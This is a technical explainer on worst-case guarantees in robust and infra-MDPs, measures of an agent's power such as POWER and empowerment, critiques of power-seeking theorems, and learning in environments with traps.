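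The agent can cover every possible goal with a finite list of strategies. If two goals differ by at most 0.05 in every state, any strategy earns the same for both to within 0.05, and their limit values are equally close. In a system with three states, rounding each payoff between 0 and 1 to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 leaves 1,000 goals. If the agent prepares one good strategy for each of them, it can guarantee a payoff within about 0.1 of the limit for every goal. Because the list is finite, all these guarantees hold after a single fixed number of days.

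## How freely the adversarial part may react

The guarantees so far hold against an adversary that can respond to the agent's past actions. An unknown part of the world may be less able to respond. For example, someone who doesn't know a lock's combination can still rely on it staying the same after each attempt.

In one game, the agent guesses a bit each day, gets 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then sees the bit.

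- If the bit is unknown but never changes, the agent can copy the bit it saw on the first day. It makes at most one mistake, so it guarantees a discounted average of at least γ, which tends to 1.
- If the environment can choose a new bit each day, but without seeing that day's guess, each day is a round of the earlier game with the switch and the dial. The agent can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin, and no more.
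- If the environment chooses the bit after seeing the guess, the agent can guarantee only 0.

The bit might also change only occasionally. If it changes on at most a tenth of the days, an agent that always repeats the last bit is wrong on at most a tenth of the days, apart from the first. The environment can limit the agent to being right on about nine-tenths of the days by changing the bit at random about once every ten days. As changes become more frequent, the share of days on which the agent can guarantee being right falls steadily from 1 to 1/2.

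Finally, suppose the environment draws the bit afresh each day, and it is 1 with a fixed probability p that the agent doesn't know. The agent can learn p and guess the likelier bit, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. In the worst case p is 1/2, so the guarantee is also 1/2, even though p never changes. Mixtures therefore matter here, although they didn't in the one-day bets on the bag of gummies. The agent knows the bit after one day if a single coin toss sets it permanently, but can never predict it if there is a new toss every day.

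| What the environment can do | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|
| Keep one unknown bit for ever | 1 |
| Change the bit on at most a tenth of the days | 0.9 |
| Draw the bit each day with a fixed, unknown probability | 1/2 |
| Choose each day's bit before the guess | 1/2 |
| Choose each day's bit after the guess | 0 |

### Rectangular uncertainty

Researchers who study robust MDPs classify unknown environments according to which of the environment's choices are independent of each other. The environment may use any *transition kernel* from a given set. A transition kernel gives the distribution over the next state for each state and action.

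- The set is *sa-rectangular* if the environment can choose the distribution for each state and action separately. An infra-MDP has this form.
- It is *s-rectangular* if the environment makes a separate choice for each state, but that choice settles the distributions for all actions in the state together.
- It is *non-rectangular* if choices in different states are linked, for example because one unknown number affects all of them.

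The guessing game takes this form if the states *Right* and *Wrong* record the last result. In the s-rectangular version, the environment chooses a probability p in each state. Guessing 1 succeeds with probability p and guessing 0 with probability 1 − p, so the environment can't make both guesses certain to fail. In the sa-rectangular version, it chooses the success probability of each guess separately, so it can. The guarantee is then 0 even if the environment must fix its kernel permanently before play begins, because choosing separately for each guess has the same effect as choosing after seeing the guess.

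*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses nearly the same game to introduce MDPs. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The other action reverses these probabilities. The system then returns to the start.

A *stationary* adversary uses the same transition kernel every day, while a *history-dependent* one can choose a new kernel each day based on everything that has happened so far. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that researchers studying robust MDPs usually assume a stationary adversary, whereas game theorists let both the agent and the adversary use the whole history.

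For discounted payoffs, how freely the adversary may react makes no difference if the set of kernels is s-rectangular, convex and compact, because both sides have optimal stationary strategies. The limit value is therefore also the same. In the guessing game, the adversary's optimal strategy is to keep p = 1/2 in both states. The result doesn't apply to the game with a constant bit because its set of kernels isn't convex.

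### Long-run averages and Blackwell optimality

The results are strongest for sa-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some stationary deterministic policy guarantees the best possible long-run average when there are finitely many states and actions and the set of kernels is compact. The policy guarantees the same average whether the adversary is stationary or history-dependent.

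If the credal sets are polytopes, this follows from a 1969 theorem by Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman on games with perfect information. Grand-Clément and colleagues extend it to curved sets, using the fact that the agent has only finitely many stationary policies without randomisation. For each policy, they pick one kernel that brings its average within ε of the worst case. They then replace each credal set with the polytope spanned by the distributions in these kernels. This changes each policy's guarantee by at most ε, and ε can be as small as we like.

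A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. When credal sets are curved, there may be no such policy. Even then, a stationary policy without randomisation is best for the long-run average exactly when its discounted loss tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. If the sets are definable, a Blackwell optimal policy exists. Nearly all the sets that researchers use are definable, including those that limit a standard distance from an estimated distribution.

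Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games*, allow the environment to use the whole history. When the uncertainty sets are polytopes, they work with an equivalent perfect-information game in which both sides have optimal stationary, deterministic strategies. The environment therefore gains nothing from using the date or the history.

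One algorithm solves the discounted game with discount factor γ = 1/2, then repeatedly halves 1 − γ and solves the game again. It stops when the two strategies are best replies to each other for the long-run average. This must happen eventually because some pair of strategies is optimal for all γ near 1. In one test, an agent crosses a slippery 9 × 9 grid, and the environment can change the probabilities of slipping. The algorithm took 19 seconds, compared with 6,497 seconds for a method based on repeated substitution.

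An environment with curved credal sets may have no best stationary strategy for the long-run average, as in the earlier example with *Start*. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if a pair of equations for the long-run average and the short-run gains around it has a finite solution, both sides have optimal stationary strategies, even against opponents that use the whole history.

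With s-rectangular sets, there may be no policy that attains the best long-run average, even if the sets are polytopes. Grand-Clément and colleagues show this with a game that has the same structure as the captain's escape from the blockaded harbour. The captain can guarantee a long-run average arbitrarily close to 1 by sailing rarely enough, but no policy guarantees exactly 1.

Blackwell optimal policies may not exist either. In another of their examples, the environment chooses a bit and the agent guesses it, only once. On the first day, the payoff equals the bit, whatever the guess. From the second day on, the payoff is 1 every day if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. Choosing 1 gives the agent a little extra on the first day, so the agent should guess 1 slightly less than half the time. The best probability is 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.444 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99. It is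 different for every γ, so no policy is optimal for two values of γ. But the agent loses very little by guessing with a fair coin, which comes within (1 − γ)/2 of the best guarantee.

### Learning a fixed world

The remaining case is an environment that chooses one kernel for all time from a set that may link every state and action. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove that the agent can then do as well as if it knew the kernel, provided that it can learn fast enough. Let α(P) be the best long-run average for an agent that knows it faces the kernel P. The guarantee for an agent that doesn't know P is

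the greatest lower bound of α(P) over all possible kernels P.

The agent can't do better than this, because in each world even an agent that knows P gets only α(P). An agent's *regret* is α(P) times the number of days, minus its expected total payoff. To do this well, the agent needs a learning method whose regret grows more slowly than the number of days, at a rate that holds for all the kernels. Its regret per day then tends to 0 in every possible world.

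The formula gives the right answer for both versions of the guessing game with a fixed unknown. If the bit is constant, α is 1 whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the guarantee is 1. If the bit is 1 with a fixed probability p, α is the larger of p and 1 − p, so the guarantee is the minimum over p, which is 1/2.

Suitable learning methods exist if the kernels are *weakly communicating*, which roughly means that the agent can get from any state to any other that matters in the long run. Without that condition, Wang and Si construct a case in which every policy has regret proportional to the number of days. When the condition holds, the discounted guarantee converges to the same limit, because a discounted average is a mixture of ordinary averages. For each goal, this limit is the lowest long-run value across the possible worlds. Taking the lowest value preserves the three conditions for an ambidistribution,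 so the agent's long-run power is also one.

A learner's total payoff after n days may still fall short of n times the long-run guarantee by an amount of order √n, because the learner must keep exploring. Wang and Si design a policy that keeps this shortfall below a fixed bound for every n. The policy starts by playing optimally for the worst possible kernel, tests whether the data fit that kernel, and switches to learning if they don't.

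Suppose the agent knows that the bit is 1 with a fixed probability of either 0.6 or 0.1. The long-run guarantee is 0.6, so the agent starts by guessing 1. If the true probability is 0.1, the agent soon notices that it is wrong too often.

### How simple can a strategy be?

Restricting the opponent to fixed probabilities doesn't change the limit value in the s-rectangular case, but it can make the agent's task easier. *Playing against a stationary opponent* studies *absorbing games*, which have only one state that play can leave. It examines how simple a strategy can be and still come within ε of the discounted value for every γ close to 1.

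As we saw, one coin toss on the first day is enough in the Big Match. But in a broader class of games that includes generalised versions of the Big Match, a strategy that depends only on the date may not be enough. Two memory states are then sufficient, and the agent can switch between them regardless of either side's moves.

We can see why by letting the opponent in the Big Match pass. On a day when it passes, the agent gets 1/2 and the guess has no lasting effect. The limit value is still 1/2. Suppose that each day the opponent plays with probability s and passes otherwise, and that when it plays, it picks 1 with probability y. If F is the probability that the agent's payoff never becomes fixed, and the agent ends up always guessing 0 unless it does, the long-run average is

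1/2 + (y − 1/2) · [1 − (1 + s)F].

The opponent can set y to 0 or 1, so to guarantee 1/2, the agent needs F to equal 1/(1 + s) without knowing s.

An agent that looks only at the date can't arrange this. It does best to spread its guesses of 1 thinly over many days, which makes F about e^(−sX), where X is the sum of its daily probabilities of guessing 1. No single X makes this close to 1/(1 + s) for every s. The best X, about 0.74, guarantees only 0.48.

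With two memory states, the agent can get as close to 1/2 as it likes. It starts *active*. On each active day, it guesses 1 with small probability ε, and if play continues, it becomes *passive* with the same probability ε. Once passive, it always guesses 0. On each active day, the payoff becomes fixed with probability εs, and the agent becomes passive with probability about ε. The probability that it becomes passive before the payoff is fixed is therefore about 1/(1 + s), as required.

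With this strategy, the agent plays as a good player would in a discounted game that stops with probability ε each day, except that the agent stops taking risks instead of the game stopping. The agent doesn't need to know s or y, or to watch the opponent.

An opponent that can change its probabilities defeats this agent in the same way it defeats one that looks only at the date. It switches from 0 to 1 once the agent has almost certainly either guessed 1 or become passive.

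*Playing against a stationary opponent* shows that in some more general absorbing games, no strategy that ignores the opponent's decisions is nearly optimal, even against an opponent who chooses actions with fixed probabilities. The Mertens–Neyman strategy still works, because it is nearly optimal against every opponent.

### Does the worst case understate power?

One objection to worst-case guarantees is that much of the world is unknown but not hostile. A patient's response to a drug may be uncertain, but it doesn't change to thwart the doctor. In the guessing game, the agent's guarantee under an infra-MDP is 0 even if the agent would guess correctly every day after the first.

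The objection is sound, but in an infra-MDP the guarantee is too low because the model treats the results of different actions as unrelated, and so ignores that one guess must be right if the other is wrong. The adversary's ability to react isn't the cause, since the equivalence for sa-rectangular sets shows that a fixed kernel would give the same guarantee.

Such links are common in practice. Wang and Si give the example of patients whose responses depend on shared factors such as genetic background. A joint confidence region for a kernel estimated from data also links the errors in all the kernel's entries. A model that keeps these links gives a more accurate guarantee but is harder to solve. The value the agent can achieve depends on what it has learned as well as on the current state, so the usual equation for the discounted value no longer holds.

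The argument for robustness is that a fixed world is also an assumption. An agent that always repeats the first bit gets nearly 1 if the bit never changes, but nearly 0 if it changes on the second day and then stays the same. Tossing a coin guarantees 1/2 in both cases. If other people or machines affect the outcome, the agent may have little reason to expect them to keep behaving as they did.

The agent doesn't have to choose between these two strategies, as long as the environment can't see each day's guess before choosing that day's bit. James Hannan showed in 1957 that an agent can do nearly as well as the better of the two constant guesses, whatever the bits are. With later versions of his method, the agent makes on average at most 59 fewer correct guesses over 10,000 days than the better constant guess would. It is therefore right on average at least 99.4 per cent of the time if the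 bit is constant, and at least 49.4 per cent if the bit can change every day.

An agent with a low worst-case guarantee doesn't have to play as if the worst case were true. Conitzer and Sandholm (2007), in *AWESOME*, treat learning to play optimally against stationary opponents as a minimal requirement for a learning algorithm in games with several agents. Against an opponent that picks 1 with a fixed probability of 0.7, for example, the agent must learn to be right 70 per cent of the time, which is more than the 50 per cent it is guaranteed in the worst case.

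The agent's power still depends on what it knows about the environment. If it knows that the bit is constant, its long-run guarantee is 1, and a model that gives 0 understates its power. If the environment chooses the bit after seeing the guess, every strategy gets 0, including those that learn.

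## Averaging power over many goals

An ambidistribution has one entry for each goal, so we can't always use it to rank two agents, such as the one with the switch and the onlooker watching fair coins. Averaging the guarantees over a probability distribution of goals gives each agent a single number, which lets us compare any two agents.

Averaging preserves the order on ambidistributions. If one agent can guarantee at least as much as another for every goal, its average is at least as high under every distribution of goals. The converse also holds, because a distribution may put all its weight on one goal. So when neither agent is at least as powerful as the other, their ranking depends on the distribution.

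For example, suppose an agent sets a switch, and an unknown party sees the switch and then sets a dial. If the payoffs of the four possible states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each switch setting guarantees the agent only the lower of two payoffs. The better of these two guarantees is 7/15 on average. An onlooker who watches two fair coins set the switch and dial expects 1/2. But if the goal depends only on the switch, the agent gets the better of two payoffs, which is 2/3 on average. The agent therefore ranks above the onlooker if more than a sixth of the goals depend only on the switch.

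### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defines an average for ordinary MDPs and calls it POWER. Take any distribution over payoff functions u with bounded payoffs, and let v(s) be the discounted value for u. Then

POWER(s, γ) = average over u of [v(s) − (1 − γ)u(s)] / γ.

The subtraction removes today's payoff, which the agent can't influence. Dividing by γ makes the remaining weights sum to one. Since v = (1 − γ)u + γT(v), the fraction equals T(v)(s), the most the agent can expect from tomorrow onwards.

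We can compute POWER by hand for three simple places, again with independent uniform payoffs.

- At a dead end, the agent has to stay for ever. Its POWER is 1/2.
- At a second place, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It gets the better of two payoffs, so its POWER is 2/3.
- At a third place, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but it has to come back the next day. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

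The last figure falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. An agent that cares only about tomorrow can take the better payoff, but a patient agent also counts later days, and it can get the neighbour's payoff only every other day.

For the captain whose chance of getting back is 0.7, POWER tends to about 0.706 in harbour and at sea, and is 0.5 once the ship is wrecked. Full control over the three states would give 0.75.

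POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ up to γ = 1, which means that it changes by at most a constant times the change in γ. Like the proof of Blackwell's theorem, the proof relies on a single agent having only finitely many stationary policies to consider. Each policy's discounted average payoff is a ratio of polynomials that stays finite up to γ = 1, so its slope is bounded. One bound then holds for all policies and goals, and taking the best policy or averaging over goals cannot increase it.

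An older single-number measure, *empowerment*, doesn't always have a limit. It is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the agent's next n actions can carry about the state n steps later. In a deterministic world this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. Suppose the agent can go from X to Y₁ or Y₂, and both lead back to X. Empowerment at X is one bit when n is odd and zero when n is even, while POWER tends to 7/12.

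Like the known-date average, empowerment measures what the agent can bring about at one date. An agent that chooses between G and B and then alternates forever has one bit of empowerment at every date after the start. But its POWER tends to 1/2, the same as for an agent with no choice.

### Guarantees against an adversary

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* deals only with chance. The extension to an infra-MDP, which appears to be new, keeps the same formula but defines v(s) as the discounted value that the agent can guarantee. For the captain facing a wind that brings the boat back with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, the limit is about 0.700, compared with 0.706 when the probability is known to be 0.7.

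By the *dominated convergence theorem*, if a sequence of functions converges at almost every point, and a single function with a finite average bounds the size of them all, then their averages converge to the average of the limit. Here the guarantee for u is never larger in size than the largest payoff in u. The average over goals therefore converges whenever the discounted value converges for almost every goal and the largest payoff has a finite average size.

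"Almost every goal" usually means every goal. Suppose the value for a goal u keeps oscillating between two levels d apart. Because guarantees are 1-Lipschitz, the value for any goal that differs from u by less than d/2 in each state must keep oscillating too. These goals form a neighbourhood of u, so if the distribution gives every neighbourhood a positive probability, a single oscillating goal is enough to violate the condition.

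With finitely many states and actions, the discounted value converges for every goal, so the adversarial average is continuous up to γ = 1. It is also Lipschitz continuous if the credal sets are polytopes, because both sides then have only finitely many stationary plans to consider. Lipschitz continuity can fail if the credal sets are curved. In the earlier example with *Start*, the value for one goal was about 2√(1 − γ), which gets steeper without limit as γ approaches 1.

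The average can converge even if the guarantees for some goals don't, because their oscillations can cancel. For example, take two copies of the crossing game, which has no limit value, and let the agent and the adversary swap roles in the second. On the first day, a fair coin sends the system either to *Low* in one copy or to the matching state in the other.

Each goal has a partner, formed by swapping the payoffs of matching states in the two copies and then subtracting every payoff from 1. If the agent can guarantee x for a goal, the most it can guarantee for the partner is 1 − x, because the two sides have exchanged moves and aims. With independent uniform payoffs, a goal and its partner are equally likely, so the average guarantee is 1/2 for every γ.

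But one goal has the crossing game's original payoffs in the first copy and a constant payoff in the second, and its value keeps swinging between levels at least 1/36 apart. The values of all nearby goals swing too. These goals have positive probability, yet the average does not change with γ. We could conclude that every goal's value has a limit only if the average converged for every distribution of goals, including those concentrated on a single goal.

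Averaging the guarantees for each goal also assumes that the adversary knows the goal. Suppose the environment chooses between roads L and R, and the agent is equally likely to want either. An environment that knows the goal can always choose the other road, so the guarantee for each goal is 0, and so is the average. If the environment had to choose without knowing the goal, the agent would get the road it wanted half the time.

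### Holding the other players' strategies fixed

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project supervised by Alexander Turner, defined a version of POWER for one-shot games with several players. Each player privately learns its own goal, drawn from a known joint distribution, and then all players move at once. A strategy is a rule for how a player moves for each goal it might have. Given a strategy for every player, a player's power is the best expected payoff it could get if the others kept to their strategies, averaged over its own possible goals.

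An agent's power can be more than it can guarantee. In the game with the switch and the dial, the agent can guarantee only 0.5, but its power is 0.7 if the opponent sets the dial to 1 with probability 0.7.

Stavrianos proves that if the players' payoffs in a game always add up to the same constant, their powers add up to at least that constant. The sum equals the constant exactly when the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. We can check this in the matching game if the opponent receives 1 whenever the agent receives 0.

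| Agent's switch | Opponent's dial | Agent's power | Opponent's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1 with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Always 0 | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the opponent wins every time, but the agent could win every time by changing its move. The total counts the same unit of payoff twice, once for the player that has it and once for the player that could take it. The total falls as players learn to take these opportunities.

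The definition covers a single round, and Stavrianos left the extension to stochastic games for later work. Whether a long-run version had a limit would depend on how the other players' strategies changed with γ. If they kept the same stationary strategies in a finite game, the agent would face an ordinary MDP, and the limit would exist. If the agent had one known goal and an opponent played optimally against it at each γ, the agent's power would be the discounted value, which has no limit in the crossing game.

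### Counting attainable goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures the power of people who share their surroundings with a robot. Heitzig and Potham want the robot to choose actions that increase this power, without needing to know anyone's goals.

A goal in their model is a set of states that a person might want to reach. Let p(g) be the discounted probability that the person reaches goal g. The person's power, in bits, is

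log₂ of the sum of p(g)^ζ over all possible goals g,

where ζ is greater than 1 and usually equal to 2. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent makes unreliable attainment count for less.

The fork between L and R illustrates the difference from POWER. The two possible goals there are to reach L and to reach R. The table uses uniform payoffs for POWER and ζ = 2 for the bits.

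| What determines the road | POWER | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The person's choice | 2/3 | 1 |
| It always leads to L | 1/2 | 0 |
| A fair coin | 1/2 | −1 |
| An adversary that knows the goal | 1/3 | −∞ |

POWER is the same for the coin as for the fixed road because it averages expected payoffs. The measure in bits is lower for the coin because two outcomes with probability one half each add less to it than one certain outcome.

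The last row uses guarantees. An adversary can prevent either goal, so both probabilities are 0, and the logarithm of 0 is −∞. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this by using predicted behaviour instead of guarantees and by requiring every possible course of events to fulfil at least one goal.

Heitzig and Potham's model does use a worst case at an earlier step, when the robot predicts how a person will plan. The robot assumes that the person expects the worst action its commitments still allow. This assumption gives the robot a reason to make commitments, because ruling out some of its own actions can only improve the person's worst case. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that people really expect the worst. The robot then computes p(g) using its actual policy and its predictions of what other people will do, averaged over their possible goals.

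*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula for an individual's power from axioms. The formula uses a logarithm so that power adds up across independent situations. It uses an exponent because multiplying all the probabilities by a common factor must never change a ranking, and the exponent is greater than 1 because of a preference for reaching goals reliably. This version of the formula takes a model of human behaviour as given and has no worst-case step.

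Both versions keep two discount factors, one for the time a person needs to reach a goal and one for the robot's concern for people's future power. Heitzig and Potham set both to 0.99 in a small simulation where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. The axioms in the later version require that a goal the person hasn't yet reached count for less than one already reached, because goals can become irrelevant over time.

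Taking the limit would be easy if everyone's behaviour stayed the same as the discount factors changed. Reaching a goal after t days contributes γᵗ, which rises to 1 as γ does, so the discounted probability rises to the probability of ever reaching the goal. An oscillation could come only from behaviour that changes with the discount factors, as the best moves do in the crossing game.

### Objections to a single number

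The most basic objection is that POWER depends on which goals we count and how we weight them. If all the weight is on the goal of being in one particular state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if it is a dead end.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* avoids having to choose one distribution by comparing many. Starting from any distribution, we can permute the payoffs among the states in every possible way. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many of the resulting distributions as the reverse. This approach still treats states as interchangeable.

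In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that adding states can then change the result. His example replaces a state in which an agent is shut down with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. With independent uniform payoffs, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, while a Dreamland with 99 states has a POWER of 0.99.

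Permuting the payoffs doesn't help, because most permutations give the states of Dreamland different payoffs. We can avoid the problem by considering only goals that give all these states the same payoff, which makes POWER 1/2 again. The ambidistribution's entries for such goals don't change when we split one state into 99. But to decide which states may have different payoffs, we need to know something about what the states mean to the agent.

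The measures in bits have the same weakness. If each state of Dreamland is a separate goal, an agent that can reach any of the 99 has more than six bits of power. Heitzig and Potham avoid using single states as goals, partly because making the model more detailed would then cause problems with the results. In the later paper, they list the choice of possible goals among the things that could go wrong. They also suggest replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by the robot's changing beliefs about what people want. The result would then depend on those beliefs as well as on what people could do.

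POWER can also be misleadingly high because it assumes the agent knows the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say a buyer has the power to win. To correct this, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* suggests using the policy the agent would choose for each goal, given what it knows. Suppose there are five final states with independent uniform payoffs. An agent that moves at random and is equally likely to end in any state has a POWER of 1/2. One that knows how to reach three states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

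Another way to account for ignorance is to consider what an agent can guarantee. If the winning ticket is one of N and the buyer knows nothing more, picking one at random guarantees a 1/N chance of winning.

A state can also have a higher average than another even though most goals favour the other. Suppose a one-way road passes three places, and the agent can stop for good at any place it reaches. It can join the road at the first place or the second. At γ = 1 and with uniform payoffs, POWER is 3/4 at the first place and 2/3 at the second. But for two thirds of the goals, the best place is the second or third, so a patient agent does better to join at the second and save a day. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents may not pursue something even if it would help them; for instance, many people would benefit from more money but would never rob a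 bank to get it.

Finally, measuring power with a single number means ranking every pair of options, including pairs we may have no good reason to rank. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies finite decision trees in which the agent's utilities are random and no outcome is favoured in advance. He proves that, without further information about the goals, no notion of power that is useful for most goals in this sense can rank all the options an agent might face.

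Tarsney also argues that power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Ambidistributions, among which full control ranks highest, give a similar result. If an agent can guarantee a payoff within 0.01 of the best possible for every goal, its average payoff is within 0.01 of the highest possible average under every distribution over goals.

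## Traps, learning and dependence on the starting state

Dropping anchor can wreck the captain's boat, and for most goals a captain can guarantee less in the long run with a wreck than with a boat. A move that lowers the long-run guarantee in this way is a *trap*. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines traps for ordinary MDPs using the limit as γ tends to 1. An action avoids traps if the limit value after taking it is at least as high as after any other action.

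The limit reflects permanent losses but not temporary setbacks. For the captain who wants to be at sea, dropping anchor once lowers the value by about 0.1, however patient the captain is. If the agent that chooses between G and B wants to be at G but first moves to B, it loses about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and this loss tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Traps matter most to an agent that doesn't yet know its environment. In an example of Kosoy's, the agent gets a reward of 1 a day as long as it takes action a, but taking action b once moves it to a state where it gets 0 forever. A second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can get 1 every day, but one that doesn't know has to guess on the first day. If it takes a with probability p, its expected regret over n days is at least (1 − p)(n − 1)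 in the first environment and p(n − 1) in the second. These bounds sum to n − 1, so one of them is at least (n − 1)/2.

A class of environments is *learnable* if there is a way of playing whose regret per day tends to 0 in every environment in the class as the horizon grows. The class of just these two environments is not learnable, although each is easy to play well on its own.

Kosoy describes two usual ways to avoid the problem. The first is to assume there are no traps. The second is to divide time into episodes and either restart the system after each one or stop counting the losses from earlier mistakes. The second approach can produce reckless agents. A learner that keeps trying random actions eventually enters every trap it encounters.

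*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* adds an advisor who can make any decision the agent hands over. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must take an action that is optimal in the long run with at least some fixed probability. With finitely many possible environments and no adversary, the agent's regret per day then shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), up to a constant, while the number of decisions it hands over grows roughly like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the expected length of the game grows from 10,000 days to 100 million, the agent hands over only about ten times as many decisions.

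*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, still lists traps as an open problem. It notes that they are especially common when there are other agents, because other agents remember what has happened. When there are traps, it is NP-hard even to approximate the plan with the best average result across possible environments, including when there are only a few environments and all are deterministic.

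### Quasicommunicating systems

Kosoy's note on ambidistributions uses the limit to define when an infra-MDP has no traps. An infra-MDP with finitely many states is *quasicommunicating* if, for every goal, the agent's limit power at every state is at least its limit power at the starting state. According to Claim 4, the class of quasicommunicating infra-MDPs is learnable.

The captain's boat fails the condition because a captain who wants to stay in harbour can guarantee a long-run payoff of 1 from there, but only 0 once the boat is wrecked. An absorbing state is not a trap if the system ends up there wherever it starts and whatever the agent does. The agent then has the same long-run power from every state, so the condition holds.

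The condition also allows for lucky breaks. Suppose the agent starts at A, where the environment may open a gate to C. From C, the agent can stay or go back. If being at C is worth 1 and being at A is worth 0, the limit value is 0 at A, because the gate may stay shut, and 1 at C. If the payoffs are reversed, the limit value is 1/2 at both. The agent can lose an opportunity by going back from C, but it never ends up with less than it had at the start.

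Such differences between the states an agent might reach cannot arise without an adversary. The limit value at the start is at least the expected limit value after any action, so if no later state has a lower limit value than the start, no possible next state has a higher one. The same argument applies to each later day.

Kosoy's definition uses the known-date limit, which wrongly identifies a trap in the process with G and B. For an agent that wants to be at G, the known-date limit is 1 at the start and 1/2 at G and B, so the first move counts as a trap. The discounted value tends to 1/2 from all three states, so by that measure there is no trap.

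The known-date condition detects every trap that the discounted value would reveal, but it can also indicate a trap where there is none. Let v be the limit of the discounted values for some goal. Since v is a fixed point of T, Tⁿv = v for every date n. Therefore, if we treat v as a goal, its known-date limit at each state s is v(s). Kosoy's condition applied to this goal gives v(s₀) ≤ v(s), which is the condition for discounted values. So it is enough to prove Claim 4 for the larger class of infra-MDPs that are quasicommunicating by the discounted measure.

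### A proof of Claim 4

Kosoy doesn't seem to have published a proof of Claim 4. But a short proof exists if the sets of states and actions are finite and known, and the agent sees the state and knows its own goal. Regret here compares the agent's payoff with what it could guarantee if it knew the credal sets.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let w be the limit value of the starting state. Some deterministic stationary policy guarantees an average payoff within a small ε of the limit value, or better, from every state over any long enough block of days. Since no state has a limit value below w, this policy guarantees an average of at least w − ε over each block, whatever state the block begins in. The agent doesn't know w or which policy this is, but it has only finitely many such policies to try.

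- It pairs every policy with each of the levels 1, 1 − ε, 1 − 2ε and so on down to 0, and puts the pairs in order, highest level first.
- It plays the first policy for block after block and keeps a running total of each block's average payoff minus the level.
- If the total falls below −√(K ln K), where K is the number of blocks in the whole horizon, it moves on to the next pair.

One of the pairs combines the good policy with the highest level that is no more than w − ε. While the agent plays this pair, the total never falls on average, whatever the environment does. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random quantities, the probability that the agent ever rejects the pair is at most 1/K². All the pairs it tries earlier have levels at least as high, and each costs at most √(K ln K) + 1 blocks' worth of payoff below its level. With m pairs, the loss per block is at most about

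m(√(K ln K) + 1)/K,

which tends to 0 as K grows. The agent therefore gets an average of nearly w − 2ε. It can make the blocks longer and ε smaller as the horizon grows, slowly enough that the loss still vanishes. If it doesn't know the horizon, it can plan for a short one and start again with twice the length each time. The absence of traps is essential, because after each failed trial the agent must still be able to guarantee w from wherever it has ended up.

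This learner is slow. With ten states, two actions and ε = 0.05, there are 21,504 pairs, and the bound on the loss falls below 0.05 only after about five trillion blocks. Better methods can help, but some systems without traps would take any learner a long time to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent enters the right password. The agent can try again after every mistake, but a random 40-bit password takes more than 500 billion attempts on average.

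### How fast can an agent learn?

Without an adversary, researchers know quite precisely how slowly regret can grow. An MDP is *communicating* if the agent can get from any state to any other. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a lower bound on the regret of any learner that does reasonably well in all such MDPs. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that matches the bound. Its regret over T days is K(M) · log T plus smaller terms, where K(M) depends on the MDP M.

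For unknown credal sets, the best results so far concern simpler settings. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a system that restarts every H days. With S states, A actions and T episodes, they obtain a regret of at most about

H√(S³AT),

ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states, two actions and a million episodes, this is about 4.5 per cent of the highest possible payoff. Their algorithm takes too long to run in practice, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √T.

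Appel and Kosoy measure the learner's regret against what an agent that knew the credal sets could guarantee. The best policy in hindsight would be too demanding a benchmark, because in some of these systems regret against it must be exponential in the length of an episode. The learner can still benefit from a favorable environment, because if several descriptions of the environment are true, its regret is low relative to the description with the highest guarantee.

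*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for a *bandit* problem, in which the agent's choices have no effect on later rounds. Each round, the agent picks a point in a ball, and the environment picks any distribution of outcomes whose mean satisfies certain linear equations, which the agent doesn't know. The learner's regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to logarithms, and no learner can do better than √T. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

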